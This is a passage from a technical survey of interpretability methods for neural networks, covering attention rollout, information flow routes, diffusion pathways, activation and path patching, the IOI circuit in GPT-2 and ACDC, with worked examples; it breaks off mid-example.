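| Twelve-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 20.9% | 100% | 0% | 9.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% | 97.9% |
| AlexNet, house numbers | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% | over 99.9% |
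| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

The third and fourth columns differ sharply. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, masking the 18% of neurons on the path changed every prediction, while masking the other 82% changed almost none. Part of this difference comes from how the path is built. It contains only neurons with positive relevance, so masking it removes evidence for the predicted class and leaves the evidence against it. On ImageNet the path is also very wide. With α = 1 it included 98.8% of the neurons, and masking that many would change most predictions however they were chosen.

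The last column shows that a neuron's relevance poorly predicts the effect of masking it. In the twelve-layer network, masking the most relevant fifth of the neurons on a path changed only 9.1% of predictions. Xie and colleagues conclude that all the neurons on the network's paths matter, but the paths could also be redundant, so that the remaining four-fifths supply enough evidence. On MNIST, masking the most relevant fifth changed more predictions than masking the entire path, and masking the least relevant fifth changed 49% of them.

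### Attention rollout and attention flow

Each attention head in a transformer assigns a weight to every position it reads from. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) explains why these weights can be a misleading map of connections. By the higher layers, the vector at each position already mixes information from many tokens, so attention to a position is no longer the same as attention to the token that started there. The weights also leave out the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector past the attention heads.

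To account for the residual stream, they average the attention weights W over the heads of a layer and combine them with the identity matrix I, which links every position to itself:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" traces attention links back to the input in two ways. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights along each route and adds up the products, which is equivalent to multiplying the attention matrices of all the layers. Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the maximum flow between an input token and the final vector.

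For example, take a two-layer model that reads two tokens, each of which can attend to the other. In the first layer, position 1 gives 0.2 of its attention to itself and 0.8 to position 2, while position 2 attends only to itself. In the second layer, position 2 gives 0.8 to position 1 and 0.2 to itself. After the correction, the second-layer weights from position 2 become 0.4 and 0.6. In the first layer, they become 0.6 and 0.4 for position 1, and 0 and 1 for position 2. Four routes lead back from the final vector at position 2:

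| Route | Weights | Product | Smallest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through position 1 to token 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| Through position 2 to token 1 | 0.6, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Through position 1 to token 2 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Through position 2 to token 2 | 0.6, 1 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Rollout adds the products and assigns 0.24 to token 1 and 0.76 to token 2. The last layer alone would suggest that token 1 matters more, because 0.8 of the attention there goes to position 1. Attention flow gives 0.4 and 1.0, which need not add up to 1 because it calculates the maximum for each token separately. Here, each maximum is the sum of the smallest weight on each route. In deeper models, routes share connections, so a maximum-flow algorithm has to keep their combined flow within each connection's capacity.

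Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, ranked the words by the effect on the prediction, and compared this ranking with the ranking by attention. In the last layer, the rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.29 for the raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a pretrained sentiment classifier, none of the three had a correlation above 0.14 with the input gradients.

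Both methods also leave out a large part of the model. An attention head multiplies each weight by a transformed vector, so the vector's length matters too, as *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5. The paper proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead. Rollout also omits the MLP layers, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout's results as describing propagation through attention, not how the model's hidden vectors change. Unlike an effective path, rollout doesn't start from a particular answer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that in a vision transformer, rollout estimates what each image patch contributes to the classifier's input vector, regardless of which class the model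 predicts.

### Early tokens and the strongest route

Abnar and Zuidema warned that their methods would favour early tokens in decoders, the type of transformer behind most current language models. Each position in a decoder can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so early tokens have many more routes to the prediction than late ones. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) calculate that in a 28-layer decoder, the token just before the last position has 28 routes, while a token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10^27. They tested three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model. On the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts, regardless of the text.

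Their alternative, RIFT, finds the strongest route. It treats each corrected attention weight c as an electrical conductance, with a resistance of 1/c, and picks the route with the lowest total resistance. In the two-token example, the best route to token 1 has a resistance of 1/0.4 + 1/0.6, or about 4.2, and the best route to token 2 has a resistance of 1/0.6 + 1/1, or about 2.7, so token 2 has more influence. The algorithm works down from the answer and stores the lowest resistance between each position and the answer. This guarantees that it finds the best complete route, whereas keeping only the strongest connections at each layer could discard that route at an early step.

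Jin and colleagues replaced selected tokens at random and measured how much the model's support for the answer changed. On 128 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, RIFT had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the effect of a single replacement, compared with 0.29 for rollout and 0.12 for flow. The effects of two random replacements of the same token had a correlation of only 0.65 with each other, so RIFT came close to the limit of what this test can measure.

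In at least 94% of prompts in every dataset, the best route from the token containing the answer stayed at that token's position for several layers, then jumped directly to the final position and stayed there. This makes sense because the tasks mostly require the model to find a letter or word in the prompt and copy it. The result doesn't show that a single route would describe an answer that combines several facts. The prompts were also short, with at most 307 tokens, and the models had at most 4 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues did not test versions of rollout and flow that correct for position.

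### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, return to cutting connections step by step, but they include the vectors and the MLP layers that rollout leaves out. Their graph has a node for each token's vector before and after every attention and MLP layer. After an attention layer, the vector at a position is a sum:

y = x + Σ_h Σ_j α_j^h f^h(x_j)

In this formula, x is the position's previous vector, α_j^h is the weight that head h gives to position j, and f^h(x_j) is the vector at j after the head transforms it. The split is exact if one holds the attention weights and the normalisation layers' scaling fixed at their values for the prompt. After an MLP layer, the sum has only two terms, the previous vector and the MLP's output.

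Ferrando and Voita score each term z by how close it comes to the whole sum:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

The symbol ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A term's importance is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all terms, which gives a share between 0 and 1. Suppose the vector (4, 2) is the sum of (3, 1), (2, 0) and (−1, 1). Its length by this measure is 6, and the three terms lie at distances of 2, 4 and 6 from it. Their proximities are therefore 4, 2 and 0, and their importances are 67%, 33% and 0%.

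The algorithm starts from the last token's vector at the top of the model, keeps every connection whose importance exceeds a threshold τ, and moves to the nodes those connections come from. Because τ applies to each connection separately, the total share that information flow routes keep can vary. The effective path instead adds connections until they supply a set share θ of the value.

The first tests used GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The routes consisted largely of attention heads that earlier researchers had identified by patching, but they also included several heads that took part in nearly every prediction, such as those that read from the previous token. Most of these general heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for similar prompts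 with three different names. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both patching and information flow routes on multilingual models, likewise found that the routes tend to give larger circuits with more general-purpose components. But information flow routes don't require carefully matched pairs of prompts.

This made it practical to study ordinary text. In Llama 2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, heads that read from the previous token and heads that join the pieces of a split word were among the most important in their layers. Some of the most important heads for addition were among the least important on general web text. Ferrando and Voita also found that nearly all the attention and MLP layers added almost nothing at the first full stop in a text, and that later tokens used that position much as they use the marker for the start of a text. This happened even when the full stop belonged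 to an abbreviation such as "St."

Manvi and Tajreen's 2026 successor, *Attention as a Routing Graph*, added a causal test. They score each attention connection by its weight times the length of the vector it carries, keep the 15 strongest connections into the answer position, and repeat this for a few steps back. They then switch off the selected connections and compare the damage with that from switching off random sets of the same size. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small, switching off the selected connections lowered the model's preference for the right name by 5.30 on average, compared with 0.13 for random ones. The method was less reliable in GPT-2 Medium on a task of continuing a repeated pattern, where it did no better than random on 19 of 100 prompts. The comparison also favours the method, because the selected connections carry far more attention than random ones. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge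 this but have not measured how much of the gap it explains.

Other recent methods differ in what they trace. When a model writes out its reasoning, the final answer may depend mainly on words it generated. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces the influence of those words back to the parts of the prompt that led to them. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) reweights the attention between tokens to count only influence that eventually reaches the answer, and uses the result to decide which tokens to reward in training. Attribution graphs trace influence between learned features, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) does something similar with components of the model's weights.

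### Where the procedure breaks

Tracing backward by contribution goes wrong most easily when large contributions cancel. In the 18-path network with the input (2, 1), the effective path is x₁ → A → D for any θ up to 1. This path contributes 12 to an output of 3, and the algorithm drops the three negative paths that offset it. The effective path therefore leaves out x₂, even though the output near this input equals 5.25 × x₁ − 7.5 × x₂ and so is more sensitive to x₂ than to x₁.

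LRP keeps negative contributions, but cancellation can inflate its scores. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives products of 100 and −99, the basic rule passes down relevances of 100 and −99. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) warns that the denominator can approach zero in such cases. A common remedy, the epsilon rule, adds a small constant to the denominator. With a constant of 1, the neuron passes down 50 and −49.5, which add up to only 0.5, so half of the relevance disappears. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) explains that a larger constant helps restrict relevance to the stronger connections. The proximity score used for information flow routes has the opposite problem. It gives both products a score of 0, because each is further from their total of 1 than zero is.

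Thresholds can also hide causes that are small individually but large together. For example, a neuron with a value of 10 might receive one product of 5.1 and 490 products of 0.01. With θ = 0.5, the effective path keeps one connection and drops the other 490, which supply 49% of the value. With θ = 0.8, it keeps 291 connections. Information flow routes would drop all 490 at any τ above 0.1%. A short path may therefore mean that the network relies on a few units, or only that the threshold removed everything else. Reporting the discarded share at each step would help distinguish the two.

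Even without a threshold, different rules can divide the same value differently. Bach and colleagues define LRP by its constraints and say explicitly that these don't determine a unique answer. The following three rules all conserve the relevance of 10 in the neuron with products of 6, 3, 2 and −1:

| Rule | 6 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the products | 6 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
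| In proportion to the positive products only | 5.45 | 2.73 | 1.82 | 0 |
| In proportion to absolute size | 5 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 0.83 |

The third rule gives positive relevance to a connection that lowers the neuron's value. Bach and colleagues use a similar rule to show that conservation alone doesn't make an explanation meaningful. The first two rules are in regular use. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) notes that rules based on the same principle differ in how sparse their results are and how much negative evidence they show.

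Transformers require more such choices. For example, if a neuron multiplies 2 by 3, activation times gradient credits each factor with the full 6, or 12 in total. The "half rule" gives each factor 3 instead. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) combined this rule with others that hold constant the attention weights and the scaling in the normalisation layers, then compared the resulting scores with the measured effects of patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for a standard approximation based on ordinary gradients. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues caution that suitable rules have to be chosen for each type of model. Such comparisons give a reason to prefer one rule over another, which conservation alone can't do.

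## Following information forward from the input

Tracing can also run forward, starting from a piece of the input, such as one pixel, and following its influence up through the layers.

### Diffusion pathways

*Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* (Lyu, Pang and Wang, 2024) presents a forward method for convolutional networks. It defines a pixel's pathway to a feature map as the union of the paths from the pixel to that map. The pathway's strength is meant to measure how much the pixel contributes to the map.

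A filter normally computes each activation from a small patch of the layer below. A forward trace follows the same weights in the other direction, from one pixel to the several activations it affects. Suppose a filter slides along a row of pixels with weights (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) for the left neighbour, the pixel itself and the right neighbour. Each pixel contributes to the activation on its left with weight 0.2, because it is that position's right neighbour. It contributes to the activation at its own position with weight −0.1 and to the one on its right with weight 0.3. From left to right, these weights are the original filter reversed. For a two-dimensional image, the filter is rotated by 180 degrees.

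Lyu and colleagues then add 1 to every rotated weight so that the pathway grows stronger from layer to layer. They also run the network normally on the same image and turn the results into masks. The ReLU mask sets the pathway to zero wherever a ReLU output zero, and the pooling mask keeps only the positions that max pooling selected. An optional channel mask removes every feature map except those judged important for the classification.

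For example, take the row of pixels (1, 1, 2, 1, 1) and a layer with two filters and no biases. In the normal run, map 1 has activations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7 at the three middle positions, so all three gates are open. Map 2 has totals of −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so only the middle gate is open. The middle pixel, with a value of 2, then spreads as follows:

| Step | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) |
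| Rotated filter plus 1 | (1.2, 0.9, 1.3) | (0.5, 2, 0.5) |
| Multiplied by the pixel's value | (2.4, 1.8, 2.6) | (1, 4, 1) |
| After the ReLU mask | (2.4, 1.8, 2.6) | (0, 4, 0) |
| Pathway strength (sum) | 6.8 | 4 |
| Pathway strength without adding 1 | 0.8 | 2 |

The pixel's strongest pathway leads to map 1. In the next layer, all the values in the fourth row spread in the same way through that layer's filters. The method repeats the procedure separately for each pixel, which takes a lot of memory.

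### Portion-hot codes

To summarise an image, Lyu and colleagues count how many of its pixels each feature map attracts. The entry for map i in layer j is

part_ij = (pixels whose strongest pathways in layer j lead to map i) / (all pixels)

An image's portion-hot code has one entry for each feature map. The entry is the fraction of the image's pixels that lead to that map, so if 256 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 × 32 image lead to a map, its entry is 0.25. A pixel can count towards several maps, because the method may keep the pixel's few strongest pathways instead of only one. VGG-16 has 5,696 feature maps in its 13 convolutional and 5 pooling layers, and the code covers all of them.

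Lyu and colleagues computed these codes for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, which classified 83% and 98% of validation images correctly. In the lower layers, the pixels of an image spread over many maps. In a picture of a car, for instance, pixels from the body of the car led to some maps and pixels from the background led to others. In the deepest layers, nearly all the pixels led to a few maps.

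Images of the same class tended to share their most popular map in some of the lower layers, while images of different classes did not. Lyu and colleagues tested this difference with an analysis of variance on 60 CIFAR-10 images, six from each class, and obtained F = 2.98, above the 2.08 needed for significance at the 5% level. With these group sizes, class accounted for about 35% of the variance, compared with the 15% expected by chance. The codes therefore contain some information about class, but this result falls well short of showing that an image's class can be read from its code.

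The comparisons with altered images use a larger sample. Lyu and colleagues made an adversarial version of each of 400 CIFAR-10 images and chose a target for each, an ordinary image from the class that the network now assigned to the adversarial version. The adversarial image's code was further from the target's code than the original image's code was, even though the adversarial image and the target received the same label. They also describe one adversarial deer whose pathways gradually approach those of an airplane, which is the opposite of the result for the 400 groups. Random noise of the same strength would be a useful control, since any noise might scramble the codes.

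They did the same with 297 groups of rotated images and 189 groups of cropped ones. Each group had an original, an altered version that kept its label, one whose label changed, and a target from the new class. The original and its two altered versions were closer to one another than any of them was to the target. Even when rotation changed the network's answer, the code stayed close to that of the original image. The code seems to follow the picture more closely than the decision, so it might help to flag a suspicious classification, but it is a poor explanation of the network's answer.

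### Adding 1 to every weight

In the small example, the pixel contributes 2 to map 2 and only 0.8 to map 1, but adding 1 makes its pathway to map 1 the stronger one. This happens because each open position adds an extra 2, the pixel's value, and map 1 has three open positions while map 2 has one. At the middle position of map 1, a contribution of −0.2 becomes +1.8, so the pixel appears to raise an activation that it lowers.

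The distortion is probably much greater in VGG-16, where a neuron in the later layers has up to 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 incoming weights. Suppose these weights are typically about 0.02 in size, as they would be at the start of training under a common initialization scheme, and are equally likely to be positive or negative. If every incoming value is 1, the weighted sum is typically about 1.4, positive or negative. Adding 1 to each weight increases that sum by 4,608.

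The pathway strength then becomes mostly a count of open routes. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (Frija-Altarac and Toews, 2025) illustrates this counting. Applying the filter (1, 1) repeatedly to a single pixel produces (1, 1), then (1, 2, 1), then (1, 3, 3, 1), where each value is the number of paths to that position. The filter (−1, 1) followed by a ReLU instead moves the pixel in one direction. A filter of (−0.02, 0.02) would move it too, but adding 1 to both weights gives (0.98, 1.02), which spreads the pixel almost evenly.

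Lyu and colleagues' main evidence for the method is that strong pathways lead to the feature maps that matter for classification. The channel mask guarantees some of this agreement because it has already removed the other maps, but two of their comparisons don't use the mask. For a few CIFAR-10 and MNIST images, they compared the ten strongest pathways in each layer with the ten most important maps, and the weakest pathways with the least important maps. The strongest pathways covered almost all of the most important maps, and the weakest mostly matched the least important ones, although they give no figure for the overlap.

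These two comparisons still use the ReLU mask, which could produce the agreement by itself. A map with many open gates is likely to have strong activations, and it also receives strong pathways because it has many open routes. Setting every weight to 1 while keeping the masks would test this. If the same maps still ranked highest, the trained filters would matter only through the masks. Lyu and colleagues don't say they left the channel mask out of the comparisons between classes or between altered images, and their published algorithm includes it.

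The concentration of pixels in a few deep maps may also have a mathematical cause. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) studied backward attribution rules, including the version of LRP that divides relevance in proportion to the positive products only. Under this rule, each layer acts as a non-negative matrix, and the paper proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices sends every starting vector in the same direction. In VGG-16, the rule gave nearly identical explanations for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image. Something similar could happen with diffusion filters, because adding 1 to each weight leaves a negative entry only where the original weight was below −1. Different pixels could then converge on the same deep maps whatever the network had learned. The theorem doesn't cover Lyu and colleagues' masks, so it calls for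 caution about their findings but doesn't refute them.

Lyu and colleagues do not report testing their method with random weights, as Khakzar and colleagues did for the pathway gradient, or removing a pathway and measuring the effect on the answer. They compared their heat maps with Grad-CAM's on 12 CIFAR-10 images and judged their own more accurate, since Grad-CAM produced the same map for all 12. However, the images were so small that they had to run Grad-CAM on a middle layer. A heat map that outlines the object is weak evidence in any case, because Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, proved that attribution rules that discard negative terms approximately reproduce the input image in a wide one-layer network with random weights.

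### Changing a single input

A more direct way to follow an input is to change it, run the network and see which activations change. The master's thesis *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (Conan, 2025) does this with small networks trained on artificial patient data. One network takes six patient characteristics as inputs and has five hidden layers of 30 neurons. It predicts both a patient's outcome and the probability that the patient received a treatment.

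Conan changes one input neuron and records which neurons in the next layer change by more than a threshold. He then patches each of those neurons in turn and follows its effect onward, as researchers also do with language models. The network keeps its real weights throughout, including their signs.

In the 18-path network with the input (2, 1), this kind of trace finds an input that the effective path leaves out. Lowering x₂ from 1 to 0 raises A from 1 to 2 and lowers B from 2 to 1. Both changes affect D, and the output rises from 3 to 10.5.

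Conan describes the traces with three scores:

- **Sparsity** is the average of 1 / (number of neurons reached) over the layers. The trace from x₂ reaches two neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second, so its sparsity is (1/2 + 1) / 2 = 0.75.
- **Success** is the share of the neurons reached that pass the effect on. It is 1 for x₂, because A, B and D all do.
- **Overlap** is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons that two traces share by the number that appear in either. It leaves out neurons where the trace stopped.

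Lowering x₁ from 2 to 0 gives a different trace. This input change alters A, B and C, and patching these one at a time reaches D and E. C's change has no further effect, so success is 4/5. The overlap with the trace from x₂ is 3/4, because both traces contain A, B and D but only the trace from x₁ contains E.

This trace also misses neuron F. Setting x₁ to 0 opens F's gate, but only because A, B and C all change together. Patching them separately never opens it. A method that follows one neuron at a time can therefore miss effects that depend on several.

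In Conan's network, some pairs of inputs used many of the same neurons and others used largely separate ones. The scores describe the shape of a trace and don't measure whether it is correct. For example, raising the threshold can increase sparsity just by hiding weaker effects. Conan also aimed to compare how the network handles treatment and patient characteristics, but the treatment enters after the shared hidden layers, so all six published traces start from patient characteristics.

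### Information relays

A researcher can run many inputs through a network and measure how much information about them a group of neurons transmits, rather than following one input at a time. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for an MNIST network with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons. Their measure uses entropy, H, which is the uncertainty about a quantity in bits. For ten equally common digits, the entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

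Let X_in be the digit in the image, X_out the network's answer and Y the states of the hidden neurons. The information that all three share is

I(X_in; X_out; Y) = H(X_in) + H(X_out) + H(Y) − H(X_in, X_out) − H(X_in, Y) − H(X_out, Y) + H(X_in, X_out, Y)

where H of several quantities is the uncertainty about all of them together. To measure one group of neurons, Hintze and Adami divide the layer into the group, Y_R, and the remaining neurons, Y_0. The relay information is

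I_R = I(X_in; X_out; Y_R | Y_0)

The bar means that every entropy in the formula is calculated with the states of Y_0 known. I_R is therefore the information that passes through the group and not through the rest of the layer.

Suppose a network perfectly separates two equally common classes, and one hidden neuron always matches the class. All seven entropies are then 1 bit, so the neuron relays 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit. If the rest of the layer contains a copy of that neuron, knowing the copy leaves no uncertainty, so all seven entropies are 0 and the neuron by itself relays nothing. A group containing both neurons still relays 1 bit.

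The formula needs discrete states, but the hidden neurons can produce any value between −1 and 1. Hintze and Adami sort each neuron's activations into two bins using k-means with K = 2. They previously split the activations at the median, which forces half into each bin even if the neuron is nearly always in one state. Twenty neurons with two states each have 2^20, or about a million, possible patterns, far more than the 60,000 training images. According to an appendix to *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, this causes little error because the measured entropy of the hidden layer was only 3.319 bits, equivalent to about ten equally common patterns.

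The search for the neurons that matter starts with all 20 in Y_R. It tries moving each one to Y_0, permanently moves the neuron whose removal reduces the relay information least, and repeats this until one is left in Y_R. This shortcut takes 210 calculations instead of the 1,048,575 needed to test every group, and about 30 seconds instead of 24 hours. Hintze and Adami also tested every group, and fewer than 0.9% carried more information than the groups the shortcut had found. If two groups carry the same information, the shortcut chooses between them arbitrarily, so redundancy can make its results misleading.

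They checked the measure on a network whose relays they knew in advance. They trained ten small networks with two hidden neurons each, one network per digit, and joined them into a single network with 20 hidden neurons. The search correctly identified each digit's pair of neurons.

Because relay information is a statistical measure, Hintze and Adami also knocked neurons out by setting their activations to 0. They chose 0 because forcing a neuron to 1 would do nothing if it was already at 1 on every image. After allowing for group size, relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in damage in the joined network and at least 45% in the ordinary one. In the ordinary network, many relay neurons could be removed individually with little loss of information, and the groups for different digits overlapped heavily. Ordinary training had spread the information across the layer, so the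 digits did not have separate sets of neurons.

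## Finding connections by intervening on them

Hintze and Adami used knockouts to check a measure they had already calculated. Other researchers use interventions to find the pathway itself. They change an activation or connection while the network runs, and include it in the pathway if the change affects the output. This gives direct evidence about causes, but the result depends on what replaces the original value and how the rest of the network reacts.

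### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two prompts. The clean prompt makes the model perform the task, and the corrupted prompt is similar but leads to a different answer. A researcher runs the model on both and stores the activations, then runs the clean prompt again with one activation overwritten by its value from the corrupted run. Everything after that point responds normally. The effect of component n is

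effect(n) = L(clean run with n patched) − L(clean run)

where L is some measure of the output. Researchers usually average the effect over many pairs of prompts.

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads that is tiny by current standards. The prompt names Mary and John, then repeats "John", and the right answer is "Mary". The researchers measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before it turns scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The task is still used as a testbed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2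 small has an accuracy of 79.7% on it, presumably by a stricter standard than whether one name scores higher than the other.

A well-chosen corrupted prompt can show what kind of information an activation carries. Wang and colleagues found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer later heads away from the repeated name. These heads could be passing on the name itself, "John", or where it first appeared. To separate the two, the researchers patched in the heads' outputs from prompts with random names in the same places, so only the position information was still correct. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they kept the right name and reversed the positions, it fell to −0.99, so the model favoured "John" on average. The heads carry both kinds of information, but position affects the output more.

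### Path patching

Patching an activation changes the input of every later component that reads it, so the result doesn't reveal which connection carried the effect. Path patching changes only what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver. The version that Wang and colleagues introduced has five steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again. Give the sender its corrupted activation and hold every other attention head at its clean one.
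3. Record what the receiver would get as input in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it respond normally.
5. Compare the output with that of the ordinary clean run.

The MLP layers are free to change in step 2, so a "direct" connection here includes routes through MLP layers but not through other heads.

The 18-path network shows why the distinction matters. The clean input (2, 1) gives an output of 3, and the corrupted input (0, 2) gives −2. A's activation is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching A lowers the output only from 3 to 2, so A looks unimportant. But changing only what D receives from A lowers the output to 0, and changing only what E receives from A raises it to 5. These two effects, −3 and +2, mostly cancel when A is patched. They add up to exactly the effect of patching A, −1, because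 the output unit sums what it gets from D and E. In a deeper network, the effects of separate connections need not add up this way.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by path patching, working backward from the output. They created corrupted prompts by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, which keeps the grammar but leaves no right answer.

Wang and colleagues first took the output as the receiver and tested each head as a sender. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had a large positive effect on the score of the right name. These "name movers" put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary", and copy whichever name they attend to. In a separate test of copying, the name they read was among the five words they favoured most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two other heads lowered the right name's score. The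 researchers speculate that these "negative name movers" limit the model's losses when it is wrong.

Next they made the name movers' queries the receiver, because a query determines where a head attends. This identified the four heads in layers 7 and 8. Tracing back from those four, they found heads that detect the second "John" and link it to the first. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. Early heads detect that a name has appeared twice, the middle heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, and the name movers then attend less to "John" and copy "Mary".

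The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when Wang and colleagues set every other head to its average activation on the corrupted prompts. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors.

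### ACDC

Tracing the circuit by hand took a long series of patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this stage with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery):

1. Draw the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and each edge carries one node's output to a later node. Choose the clean and corrupted prompts and a threshold τ.
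2. Start at the output and visit the nodes in order, back to the input.
3. At each node, try cutting each incoming edge in turn. A cut edge carries its activation from the corrupted run.
4. If the cut moves the model's output distribution by less than τ, keep the cut. Otherwise restore the edge.
5. When no nodes are left, the remaining edges are the circuit.

The rule for keeping a cut is

D_KL(G ‖ H_new) − D_KL(G ‖ H) < τ

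where D_KL is the KL divergence, G is the full model's prediction, H is the prediction with all earlier cuts in place, and H_new is the prediction with the new cut as well. Because τ limits each cut separately, small losses can build up. With τ = 0.0575, for example, 100 cuts that each add 0.01 would all pass, and the divergence would reach 1.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that other researchers had already traced by hand. In the "greater-than" task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. The manual study had also found all 68, and they covered all five component types in its circuit. On IOI, ACDC kept nine heads, all among the known 26, and these nine are enough to perform the task. In a small model that completes Python documentation, ACDC kept 34 edges, close to the 37 in the manual circuit, and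 included a head that the original researchers had added only later.

ACDC misses components that work against the right answer. The IOI run left out the negative name movers, which appeared only when Conmy and colleagues lowered τ from 0.0575 to about 0.004. The lower threshold kept 443 edges and brought in many heads that the manual study had not described. Conmy and colleagues also warn that the manual circuits are an imperfect standard, since they probably include unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. The threshold and the output measure also varied from task to task, and someone tracing an unknown circuit would have no known answer to help choose them.

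### The choice of corrupted input

An intervention can detect only what differs between the clean and the corrupted run. Suppose ACDC traces the 18-path network on the clean input (2, 1), with the change in the output in place of the KL divergence and τ = 0.5. Two corrupted inputs give two different circuits:

| Corrupted input | Its output | Connections kept between the hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
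| (0, 2) | −2 | A → D, A → E, C → F |
| (4, 2) | 6 | A → D, B → D |

B has an activation of 2 on both (2, 1) and (0, 2), so patching it changes nothing and the first circuit omits it. C is inactive on both (2, 1) and (4, 2), so the second circuit omits it. Both circuits are correct, but the first explains why the output is 3 rather than −2, and the second explains why it is 3 rather than 6. The first circuit includes E and F even though they are inactive on the clean input, because activating them would change the output.

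The same thing happens in language models. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with their average over prompts containing three random names. An average over ordinary IOI prompts would still contain the fact that a name is repeated, because every such prompt repeats one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, change only the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally". "Mary" and "John" are then about equally likely, so the comparison isolates the effect of the repetition. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues swap the two names, which makes the other name the right answer.

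Conmy and colleagues found a failure of this kind in two small transformers that run a known program. ACDC couldn't find the components that depend only on a token's position until they also scrambled the positions in the corrupted inputs. Even then, ACDC did poorly with activations from corrupted inputs, but it recovered both circuits perfectly when activations were replaced with zeros. On the Python task, zeros did much worse. At the same threshold, they produced a circuit with 177 edges instead of 98, and its predictions were further from the model's. Zero can lie well outside an activation's normal range, so later components may fail for reasons unrelated to the task. A report of a traced circuit should therefore always state what replaced the missing activations.

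### Gradient shortcuts

ACDC runs a separate experiment for every edge, which becomes slow in large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Hanna and colleagues credit to Neel Nanda, estimates the effects of all the edges together from the gradient. For an edge from sender u to receiver v, the score is

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

Here z_u and z′_u are the sender's clean and corrupted activations, and ∇_v L is the gradient of the output measure with respect to the receiver's input on the clean prompt. The score is the change in what the sender transmits times the output's sensitivity to that change.

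Like NeuronMCT, the estimate fails when the output is saturated, meaning that small changes no longer affect it. Conmy and colleagues give the example

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

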